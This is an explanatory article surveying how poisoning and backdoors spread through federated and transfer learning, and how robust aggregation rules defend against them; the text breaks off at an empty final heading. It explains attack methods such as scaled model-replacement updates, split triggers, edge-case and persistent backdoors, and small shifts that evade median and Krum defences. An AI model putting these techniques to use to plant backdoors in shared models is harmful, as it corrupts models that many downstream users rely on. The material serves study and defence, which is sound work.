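# How unsafe behaviour spreads through federated and transfer learning

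## What are federated and transfer learning, and how does behaviour pass through them?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties without requiring them to hand over that data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a single shared model. Google has used this method to train word prediction in its Android keyboard. Transfer learning adapts a model already trained on one task to another task. For example, a hospital might adapt a public image model to its own X-rays.

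A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In both federated and transfer learning, one party passes weights to another, and the receiver usually can't see the data that shaped them. A fault in the weights, whether planted or accidental, can therefore reach people who never saw where it came from.

### One round of federated learning

The term comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who wanted to train on the photos and typed messages on people's phones without collecting them. A participant is any device or organisation that trains on its own data (papers often write "client"). The shared model, or "global model", is the one the server keeps and gives out. Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in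 Federated Learning*, describe a typical one roughly like this:

1. The server picks some of the participants that are available. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current shared model and a program for training it.
3. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received.
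4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model. The next round starts from there.

In many deployments the server never sees a single participant's update, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows it only the sum.

The standard rule for the averaging step is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still call it the most widely used. The new shared model is the average of the participants' local models, weighted by how much data each one has:

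w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is participant k's value for a given weight after training, nₖ is the number of training examples participant k has, and n is the total number of examples across all participants in the round. The server applies the formula separately to each weight in the network.

Take one weight and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records, which return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new shared weight is

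0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44

An unweighted average would have been about 0.37, so the weighting moved the result toward the largest hospital's value. Averaging the updates gives the same result. If the round began at 0.3, the three updates are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, their weighted average is +0.14, and 0.3 + 0.14 is 0.44. The formula does not check the values it receives. If the smallest hospital had returned 1.2 instead of 0.2, through a bug or on purpose, the shared weight would be 0.54, and all three hospitals would receive it.

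McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging two separately trained networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model, so they have all participants in a round start from the same weights. If each participant took a single training step on all its data before averaging, the procedure would amount to ordinary training on the pooled data. FedAvg lets participants take many steps between averages because sending models back and forth is the main bottleneck, but the local models drift apart as a result. Some systems also move the shared model only part of the way toward the average. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the server multiplies the combined updates by a constant that sets how far the shared model moves in one round.

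Some systems called federated learning no longer work this way. Avent and colleagues' definition required raw data to stay with the participant. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) instead defined federated learning by the participant's control over who may compute what with the data. Google's newer keyboard system fits only the later definition. As *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to sealed server hardware, which can decrypt them only for programs that Google has published in advance. All the training then happens on the server. Because phones never compute updates, it seems a dishonest participant could interfere only by supplying bad data. Most research on attacks assumes the older arrangement, in which participants compute the updates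 themselves.

### Many phones or a few organisations

Federations come in two sizes. In cross-device federation, the participants are phones or other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. A given phone will probably take part once or never, and the server has to expect at least 5% of the phones in a round to drop out. In cross-silo federation, the participants are organisations, such as hospitals training a diagnostic model or banks training a fraud detector. There are usually no more than a hundred of them, according to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. They are nearly always online, and most take part in every round.

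The size matters because each participant's weight in the average is nₖ/n. Among 1,000 phones with equal amounts of data, each has a weight of one thousandth; among the three hospitals above, even the smallest has a weight of one tenth. Avent and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls one participant may be insignificant among phones but could be very powerful among organisations. An attacking organisation can also repeat its attack over many rounds and adjust it as it goes. But the server in a cross-silo federation knows who its participants are, while a cross-device server typically works without identifiers, and almost anyone can own a phone.

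### When participants' data differ

Participants' records are almost never random samples from one population, which makes FedAvg harder to reason about. One person's phone, for example, reflects that person's habits. Such data is usually called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed") or, more plainly, non-identical. Formally, participant i draws its examples, each an input x with a label y, from its own distribution Pᵢ(x, y), which differs from one participant to the next.

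Avent and colleagues sort the differences between participants' data by what varies. The inputs can differ, as when people write the same word with a different slant. Some labels can be more common in some places than in others, as with kangaroos, which appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos. The same label can also look different from place to place, since a parked car in January is under snow only in some regions. People may need different labels for the same input, because the most likely next word in a sentence depends on who is typing. Participants also hold very different amounts of data.

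One shared model can in principle serve everybody when only the inputs differ, because the right answer to a given input is the same everywhere, but no single model can be right for all if the same input calls for different answers. Suppose the hospital with 600 records labels borderline scans as positive and the two smaller hospitals label them as negative. The average will be closer to the large hospital's labelling, and the smaller hospitals will receive a model that partly follows it, although no hospital did anything wrong.

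Non-identical data also make bad updates harder to recognise, because honest participants' updates already differ for legitimate reasons. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that attackers can exploit this skew. Avent and colleagues list the real pattern of differences between participants as an open question. They observe that most experiments create non-identical data by splitting an existing data set by label, which imitates only one of several kinds of difference.

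### Transfer learning

In transfer learning, one party trains a source model, typically on a large general data set, and publishes or sells it. Another party, perhaps years later, adapts it to a target task by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. Unlike federated learning, this process needs no rounds or server.

How much of the source model survives depends on which weights the second party allows to change. A network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The method that takes the least computation is to replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into an answer, and train only the new one. A model that sorted photographs into a thousand everyday categories can be adapted this way to sort X-rays into two, with every layer below the last unchanged. The second party can also retrain more of the upper layers,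 or allow every weight to change, which is called full fine-tuning. Even full fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and may not move them far.

With large language models, full fine-tuning is expensive, and many people train an adapter instead. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A layer's weights form a matrix W₀ with d rows and d′ columns. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds a correction to it:

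W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

B is a matrix of d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d′ columns, and α is a constant the user chooses to scale the correction. Training changes only A and B. The rank, r, is small. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Such a correction can change the layer's behaviour in only a few independent directions, though these may be enough.

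The two kinds of learning overlap. A federated model can serve as a source model, and a participant can fine-tune the shared model for its own use. Several parties can also fine-tune one language model together by sending updates to a server. In 2024, this joint fine-tuning was still largely a research topic. Daly, Eichner and colleagues reported that year that production systems, especially those on phones, could reliably train only models with millions of parameters.

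### Three routes from one model to another

In federated learning, behaviour can also spread through averaged updates, a route specific to this method. Whatever a participant's data taught its local model enters the average with weight nₖ/n, which dilutes it. The participants that the server selects in later rounds then train on top of that average. Their training may remove the contribution, or strengthen it if the same participant or similar ones keep sending it.

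In transfer learning, behaviour passes through inherited weights. The recipient starts with a complete copy of the source model, including any behaviour that nobody thought to test, and only the recipient's own fine-tuning can change it afterwards. If that fine-tuning uses an adapter, the original weights W₀ stay the same, but the network computes with W₀ plus a correction. Both wanted and unwanted behaviour from the source model can therefore change even though W₀ does not.

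The remaining route is training data written by another model, which involves no sharing of weights. Someone fine-tunes a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model produced. If the text is visibly bad, for example full of wrong dosages, the student unsurprisingly picks this up. The stranger case is called subliminal learning. In the set-up that Nief and colleagues study, researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and then ask the student for its favourite animal. Learning is subliminal if the student now favours cats. Nief and colleagues argue that in openly available models this effect is a fragile by-product of the adapter's rank and the wording of the prompt, and so an unstable channel. Their argument doesn't apply to the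 ordinary case, in which the unwanted behaviour is visible in the text.

### Poisoning, and faults that nobody intended

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, for instance by swapping labels. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the weights or the submitted update. Within a federation, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since bad examples change the update. An attacker who writes the update by hand doesn't need to find examples that would produce it. Avent and colleagues conjecture that this makes model poisoning provably stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. Outside federations, model poisoning can mean offering a tampered source model for download.

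Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model perform worse overall. Its extreme form is the Byzantine attack, in which compromised participants can send any values. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on a chosen minority of inputs.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger, while the model otherwise works normally. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists them separately. The distinction is useful because a targeted attack on one particular photograph needs no trigger.

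The trigger may be a pattern of pixels that the attacker has to add to each image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrate on semantic backdoors, where the trigger is something already in the scene. For example, the model might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Nobody needs to alter the image when the model is in use, so an innocent user can set off the backdoor. There is no sharp line between backdoors and untargeted attacks, because a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every input ruins the model.

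The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. If the attacker wants striped cars labelled "bird" and the model labels 150 out of 200 that way, the rate is 75%. The rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that labels every image "bird" also has an attack success rate of 100% but is too inaccurate to deploy.

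Many faults arise without an attacker. Avent and colleagues list bugs in the software that prepares the data, wrong labels and unreliable participants. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, which is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks but means that the official vocabulary doesn't cover accidental faults. The loss of safety training, the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, can be either deliberate or accidental.

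FedAvg treats a mistaken update exactly as it treats a malicious one of the same size, and copying a source model copies its accidental faults along with any planted ones. Intention matters more for detection, because an attacker can pick a rare trigger and shape the update to look ordinary, while someone who mislabels a folder of scans does neither. Even so, I doubt that accidents are easier to detect in general. A software fault on every phone of one make would push thousands of updates in the same direction at once, and a server that looks for outliers would not find it.

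## How can one participant change the model that everyone receives?

A participant who trains on bad examples but otherwise follows the protocol usually has little lasting effect on the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this kind of data poisoning the naive approach. In their experiments, averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution, and the rest quickly disappeared from the shared model. The attacker had to take part often, and even then the poisoning was very slow.

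A backdoor fades from the shared model because honest participants keep training it. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) give an example in which an attacker has raised one weight and the backdoor works only while that weight stays high. If the ordinary task uses the same weight, honest participants may lower it again in any later round, even if nobody has noticed the backdoor. The backdoor therefore becomes less likely to survive with each round.

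### Scaling the update to survive the average

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how an attacker can cancel out the dilution, using a method they named model replacement. Before the phone sends its update, the attacker enlarges it by the same factor that averaging will shrink it by.

Their server combines updates by this rule:

G′ = G + (η / n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

G is the shared model at the start of the round, G′ is the next shared model, and Lᵢ is participant i's local model. The sum runs over the m participants in the round. n is the number of participants in the whole federation (in the FedAvg formula it was the number of training examples), and η is a constant that sets how far the shared model moves. When η = n/m, the next shared model is the plain average of the local models.

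The attacker first trains a model X that performs the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. The aim is to make the server's next model equal X. Putting X in place of G′ and solving for the attacker's own submission, L*, gives

L* = G + (n / η) · (X − G) − (sum of the honest updates)

The attacker can't see the honest updates, so it can't compute the last term. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that this term is close to zero. Near convergence the shared model has already learned what participants have in common, and what remains in their updates reflects the peculiarities of each one's data. These differences mostly cancel when the server adds them up. Without the last term, the formula becomes

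L* ≈ G + (n / η) · (X − G)

So the attacker multiplies its update by n/η. For example, an attacker might want to move one weight from its shared value of 0.50 to 0.90 in a federation with n = 100 and η = 1. If it returns 0.90, its update is 0.40 and the server moves the weight by 0.40/100 = 0.004, to 0.504. If it multiplies the update by 100, it returns 40.50 and the server moves the weight by 40/100 = 0.40, to 0.90.

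The attack can work even if the honest updates don't cancel perfectly. If nine honest participants in the same round each submitted an update lowering the weight by 0.05, they would together lower it by 0.0045, to 0.8955. But early in training, honest updates are large and tend to point in the same direction, so they pull the model further from X and soon overwrite the backdoor.

When FedAvg weights updates by data size, the attacker multiplies its update by the total number of examples in the round divided by its own number of examples. An attacking hospital with 100 of the round's 1,000 records would multiply its update by ten. A participant might also overstate how much data it has. For this reason, Wen, Geiping and colleagues consider weighting by data size unsafe without further precautions, and study only unweighted averages (*Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, 2022).

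### What one attacker achieved in 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. The first was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the photographs unevenly among 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The second was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with each of 83,293 users as a participant and 100 taking part in each round. The scaling factor n/η was about 100 in both tasks.

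Most of the backdoors were semantic. The image model was meant to label a car as a bird if the car was green, had racing stripes, or was in front of a vertically striped wall. The word predictor was meant to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

A single attacker was able to insert a backdoor in one round. Accuracy on the backdoor task rose immediately to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the ordinary task did not drop. Data poisoning alone did not insert the backdoor in one round. In another test, the attacker inserted ten word-prediction backdoors at once, and the shared model reached at least 90% accuracy on each.

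An attacker who controls several participants has more chances to be selected. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of participants worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit data, controlling 8 of 80,000 participants was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. With random selection, those eight would get about one turn between them, so the result depends heavily on how much a single turn achieves. Data poisoning needed far more participants for a similar effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the number at 400 in their introduction but at 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in their results.

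For each image backdoor, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back only three photographs and measured accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions. They also arranged the data so that only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. They report that the attack still works when honest participants have similar pictures, but that the backdoor fades from the model faster.

A semantic backdoor could make every car that runs the shared model mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign, without any change to the billboards. An attacker without a backdoor would have to tamper visibly with hundreds of billboards to get the same result. An attacker can also control when a semantic backdoor is triggered by choosing a feature that only they will produce, such as an unusual hat.

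### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker controls several participants. The attacker splits a pixel pattern, which serves as the trigger, into pieces and gives each participant one piece to train on. Averaging combines what the participants taught the model, so the attacker can activate the backdoor by showing the model the whole pattern, although no participant trained on all of it.

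Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker with the whole trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, repeats the claim that DBA is more successful and stealthier. But Xie and colleagues' comparison was unequal, because four attackers submit more poisoned updates than one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers.

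They ran that comparison in 875 simulated trainings. Using four or fourteen attackers instead of one raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among a fixed number of attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned the same way. Lian and colleagues also imitated one of the original DBA experiments, in which four attackers take turns submitting scaled updates. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had submitted once. Four attackers with the whole trigger did even better, and a single attacker who submitted four times came within 6.1 points of those four. So the number of poisoned updates explains most of DBA's advantage.

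Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. In models trained on the pieces, the most effective single piece reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. The attackers had in effect planted several triggers. Layout also mattered, and with the pieces far apart, the split trigger outperformed the whole one on several image sets. Lian and colleagues tested only pixel patches and FedAvg, with five runs per setting, and added the layout tests after they knew the main results.

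### Choosing inputs that nobody else has

Some of the 2018 backdoors lasted longer than others. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that this was because green cars were closer to honest participants' data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used this difference to design an attack. Their edge-case backdoor targets inputs that a normal model would get right but that hardly ever occur in anyone's data. Formally, every targeted input x has a probability P(x) ≤ p, where p is small but greater than zero. They exclude inputs of zero probability because these are easier to detect.

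Researchers made a CIFAR-10 model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and made a digit reader mistake sevens from a set of Swedish handwritten digits for ones. Honest participants have almost no such examples, so their training seldom corrects the mistake. If 0.5–1% of users were attackers, data poisoning could then succeed without scaling up their model updates. The 2018 finding that data poisoning does poorly in federated learning therefore depends on which inputs the attacker chooses.

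An edge-case backdoor affects few people, but they may all belong to the same small group. Wang and colleagues mention photographs of particular ethnic groups and handwriting styles that are uncommon in the United States. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a model that can be fooled by small changes to its input is also vulnerable to backdoors. Most neural networks can be fooled this way, which suggests that backdoors will be hard to eliminate.

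### How long a backdoor lasts

Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack makes a backdoor last by choosing which weights to change rather than which inputs to target. In a typical round, a small share of the weights accounts for most of the change in the shared model. The attacker uses the previous round's change to estimate which weights these are and keeps the backdoor out of them, so honest participants seldom change the weights it depends on.

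Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds, after the attacker's last appearance, for which backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. In their leading example, a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary attack lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin 67. They also tried triggers of different lengths, with an attacker who took part in 80 rounds, and a larger federation, where the attacker took part in 150:

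| Setting | Ordinary attack (rounds) | Neurotoxin (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger, 10 devices per round | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger, 10 devices per round | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger, 10 devices per round | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 devices per round | 56 | 154 |

The advantage is greatest for a single common word, which honest participants type constantly, so they keep changing its weights. Lian and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin to images and found that their version did worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they warn that it may perform worse than the tuned original.

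In another approach, by Wen and colleagues, the attacker simulates several future rounds of honest training on its own data and looks for an update that would survive them. In one experiment, the attacker supplied 100 of about 20,000 total contributions, all at random points in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, backdoor accuracy was still 60%, compared with 20% for a version of the 2018 attack.

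When an attacker inserts a backdoor also affects how long it lasts. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, backdoors inserted in the first rounds quickly disappeared, while those inserted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last a long time. In their CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the backdoor fell after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. Their explanation is that the attack had moved the shared model toward a region of backdoored models, and honest training then moved it further into that region.

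Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own schedule. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) describes a variant of DBA that gives each attacker a different combination of pieces. Lian and colleagues cite its success rates after 120 honest rounds as 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. But the variant uses 14 attackers, and when they gave 14 attackers the whole trigger instead, most of the advantage disappeared. Twelve of the nineteen studies in their review don't report what happens after the attackers stop.

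Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues estimate in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that training a model across phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a backdoor that lasts 150 rounds will reach the finished model only if the attacker inserts or renews it near the end. In some systems, however, training never finishes, and participants keep updating the model after its release. The attacker then has repeated chances to insert a backdoor, and anyone who uses the model while the backdoor lasts is exposed to it.

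### How realistic the attacks look now

Later researchers doubt that model replacement would work in its original form. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) describes it as effective but prone to detection. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, call it "less realistic in practical federated learning systems" because an attacker would typically need privileged access and precise control over how the server combines updates. They consider it more realistic for attackers to send poisoned updates over many rounds, but add that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish.

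Wehbi and colleagues give no experiment to support this judgement, and it overstates what the attack requires. The attacker in the 2018 experiments controlled only its own participants and had no influence over the server's rule, but it did need information to choose its scaling factor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that participants typically don't know n or η, though an attacker can estimate the factor by trial. The estimate needn't be exact, since factors well below 100 also gave high backdoor accuracy on Reddit.

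Taking part in enough rounds is a more serious obstacle for an attacker. Wen and colleagues argue that attacks over many consecutive rounds are unrealistic among phones, because the server picks participants at random from a large pool. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in their repeated DBA attack on images by including every attacker in every round. The objection is much weaker for a federation of hospitals or banks, where an attacking organisation would take part each time.

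The scaled update also stands out, since in the example above it is 40 when an unscaled one would be 0.40. A server can cap the size of each update, and Wen and colleagues report that industrial systems commonly do. But attackers who know how a server screens updates can train their models to pass, and a cap doesn't stop a slower attack that stays within it. The lifespans reported in Neurotoxin and the 60% reported by Wen and colleagues both come from experiments with a cap.

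## How well do robust averaging rules keep bad updates out?

Robust aggregation replaces the server's plain average of updates with a rule that limits how far a few bad ones can move the shared model. The cap on update size is the simplest example. Most other rules work only if the server can read each participant's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Four rules applied to the same updates

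Norm clipping is the formal name for the size cap. The norm of an update Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the server shrinks the whole update to that length before averaging:

clipped Δ = Δ · min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

With a threshold of 1.5, the update (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (0.9, 1.2). It still points in the same direction.

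The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both combine participants' values for each weight separately. For the median, the server takes the middle value. For the trimmed mean, it drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest, with m set to the expected number of attackers.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates and keeps only one:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
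2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances, where n is the number of updates and f the number of attackers it allows for.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest total and discards all the others.

A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

Suppose five participants return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for one weight, and the last is an attacker. The honest average is 1.05. In another round, all five are honest, but four return 0 and one returns 5 because its data are different. With one value trimmed at each end and f = 1, the rules give:

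| Rule | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.84 | 1 |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.3 |
| Median | 1.1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 (tied) | 0 |

All four rules limit the effect of the value of 100, but clipping does so only because its threshold suits the data. With a threshold of 50, the result would be 10.84.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

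The right-hand column shows that these rules can also suppress honest updates. If the fifth participant is a hospital with unusual patients, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all remove its influence on this weight, and clipping reduces it by 70%. The median can also cancel honest updates when no participant is an outlier overall. If three participants return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average changes every weight by 1/3, but the median change to each weight is 0, so the model stays the same.

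In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many rules on CIFAR-10, with the photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. They included three further rules. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then averages the values closest to the median. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates furthest out along it. The table also includes CRFL, which has a formal guarantee explained later in this section.

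| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Points below plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6 | – |
| Norm clipping | 86.6 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| DnC | 86.1 | 0.5 |
| RFA | 84.6 | 2.0 |
| Median | 84.2 | 2.4 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 | 5.5 |
| CRFL | 64.1 | 22.5 |
| Krum | 46.9 | 39.7 |

These results appear to be from runs without attackers, since the plain average's 86.6% matches the figure Shejwalkar and colleagues give elsewhere for an unattacked model. The trimmed mean's perfect score may mean little, because they set m to the number of attackers, and with no attackers the rule is the same as the plain average. Krum loses heavily because it discards all but one update each round.

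The drop in accuracy from a robust averaging rule varies a lot with the set-up, so results from one federation are a poor guide to another. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also trained on CIFAR-10 without attackers, but with 20 participants who each sent an update after a single batch of data. Krum lowered accuracy by only 8.6 points, while the median lowered it by 19.9.

### Two limits that no rule can avoid

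A server that sees only the updates needs an honest majority to limit the error attackers can cause. Suppose half the participants return 0 for a weight and the other half return D. If the first half are honest, the right answer is 0, and if the second half are honest, it is D. The server receives the same updates either way, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least D/2 in one of the cases. Since attackers can make D as large as they like, the possible error has no limit. With an honest majority, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

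Some rules need more than a bare majority of honest participants. If n is the number of participants and f the number of attackers, Krum needs n to be greater than 2f + 2 and Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3, according to the 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. In a federation of 20, Krum can therefore allow for at most eight attackers and Bulyan for at most four.

When honest participants' data differ, some error remains even with very few attackers. The argument is almost the same. Let a share δ of the participants return D and the rest return 0. If everyone is honest, the right answer is the overall average, δD. If the unusual participants are attackers, the right answer is 0. Again the server can't tell which case it is in, so whatever it answers, in one case it is wrong by at least

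δD / 2

In the example with four values of 0 and one of 5, δ is 0.2 and D is 5, so the unavoidable error is 0.5. The median is 0, which is correct if the fifth participant is an attacker and wrong by 1 if it is honest. An answer of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5 in either case, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

The bound can also be written in terms of the variance of honest updates. When everyone is honest, this variance is δ(1 − δ)D², which is 4 in the example. The squared error is at least δ/4 times that variance. More participants don't help if the share of possible attackers stays the same. More rounds don't help either, because the gap comes from a real difference in data, not from noise that would average out.

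### Small shifts inside the normal spread

Attackers can do harm without sending extreme values. In 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg described an attack, "A Little Is Enough", in which the attackers estimate how much honest updates normally vary and all shift their own slightly in the same harmful direction. Their updates stay closer to the average than some honest ones.

For example, five honest participants might return 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.0, while two attackers both return 0.8. None of these values looks like an outlier. The median falls to 0.9, and so does the trimmed mean with two values dropped at each end. Krum, set to allow for two attackers, picks the attackers' value of 0.8, because two identical updates are each other's closest neighbours. The plain average is 0.94, which is closer to the honest average than the result of any of the three robust rules.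 A single shift this small would do little harm, but the attackers can repeat it for every weight and in every round.

The same thing can happen in real training. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with 10% of participants malicious, accuracy fell to 37.1% with plain averaging, 36.2% with the trimmed mean and 31.9% with the median. With Krum, it was 73.3%, almost the same as without an attack. Yet in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the attack had little effect on CIFAR-10, with average accuracy across the defences at 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without an attack. They attribute this to the standard formula for the size of the shift, which gave values too small for this data set, and conclude that attackers would have to tune the size by hand. A defence may therefore pass this test only because the attack was badly tuned.

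Most robust rules guarantee only that their result is within some distance of the average of the honest updates. Late in training that average is close to zero, so attackers can make the result point the wrong way without violating the guarantee. Attackers can also copy one honest participant's update. Each copy is a normal update, but together they give that participant's data too much weight, and the effect is greater when participants' data differ.

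### Rules that use a reference or look for groups

A server can get around both limits if it knows something besides the updates. In FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server keeps a small clean data set and trains on it each round to produce an update of its own, g₀. It then gives each participant's update gᵢ a trust score based on the angle between the two:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

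An update gets a score of 1 if it points the same way as the server's own update, g₀, and 0 if it is at a right angle to g₀ or beyond. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their scores. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0), and three participants return (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−10, 0). Their scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the weighted average is (0.85, 0.3). The third update has no effect, however large it is, because its score is 0.

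FLTrust works without an honest majority, but the server needs clean data that resemble the participants' own, which it usually lacks in a federation. A participant whose patients differ from those in the server's sample will probably get a low score. FLTrust can also give a high score to an update that carries a backdoor in a small part of it, because an update that mostly improves the ordinary task points in roughly the same direction as the server's own update.

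In FLAME (Nguyen et al., 2022), the server groups updates by the angles between them and keeps the main group. It clips the remaining updates to their median norm, averages them, and adds enough random noise to drown out any remaining backdoor. The method doesn't need a clean data set, but it relies on honest updates pointing in similar directions.

Clustering rules can rest on opposite assumptions. A defence called Auror is based on the assumption that honest participants send similar updates and attackers' updates stand out. FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other, on the assumption that honest participants with different data will send different updates, while attackers working together will send similar ones. Each rule could penalise honest participants in the kind of federation the other was designed for.

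### What a certificate covers

The rules so far give no guarantee against any particular backdoor. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first framework that gives one in federated learning. After each round, the server clips the whole shared model, rather than the individual updates, and adds random noise to its weights. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the finished model (1,000 in the experiments) and uses the answer that most of them give for each input.

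The certificate applies to one input at a time. It guarantees that the majority answer is the same as it would have been if the attackers had trained on clean data, provided that the backdoor is small enough. "Small" refers to how far each poisoned training example is from its clean original. If all attackers are alike, the largest distance the certificate covers has the form

radius = C · σ / (R · γ · q)

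Here σ is the amount of noise added in the round of the attack, R is the number of attackers, γ is the factor by which they scale their updates, and q is the share of their training examples that they poison. C covers all other factors, including the margin between the top answer and the runner-up. Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius. Adding more noise increases the radius but also makes the model less accurate, which fits the 64.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues report.

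The guarantee is only that the backdoor didn't change the model's answer, which may still be wrong. To calculate the radius, the server has to assume values for R, γ and q, which a real attacker wouldn't disclose. The proof also requires that all attackers act together in a single round and never return, and that the training loss is convex, so that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, on handwritten characters and loan records. In theory, their radius grows without limit as more honest rounds follow the attack, but only if the attackers stay away, and the attackers in the previous section often came back.

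### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

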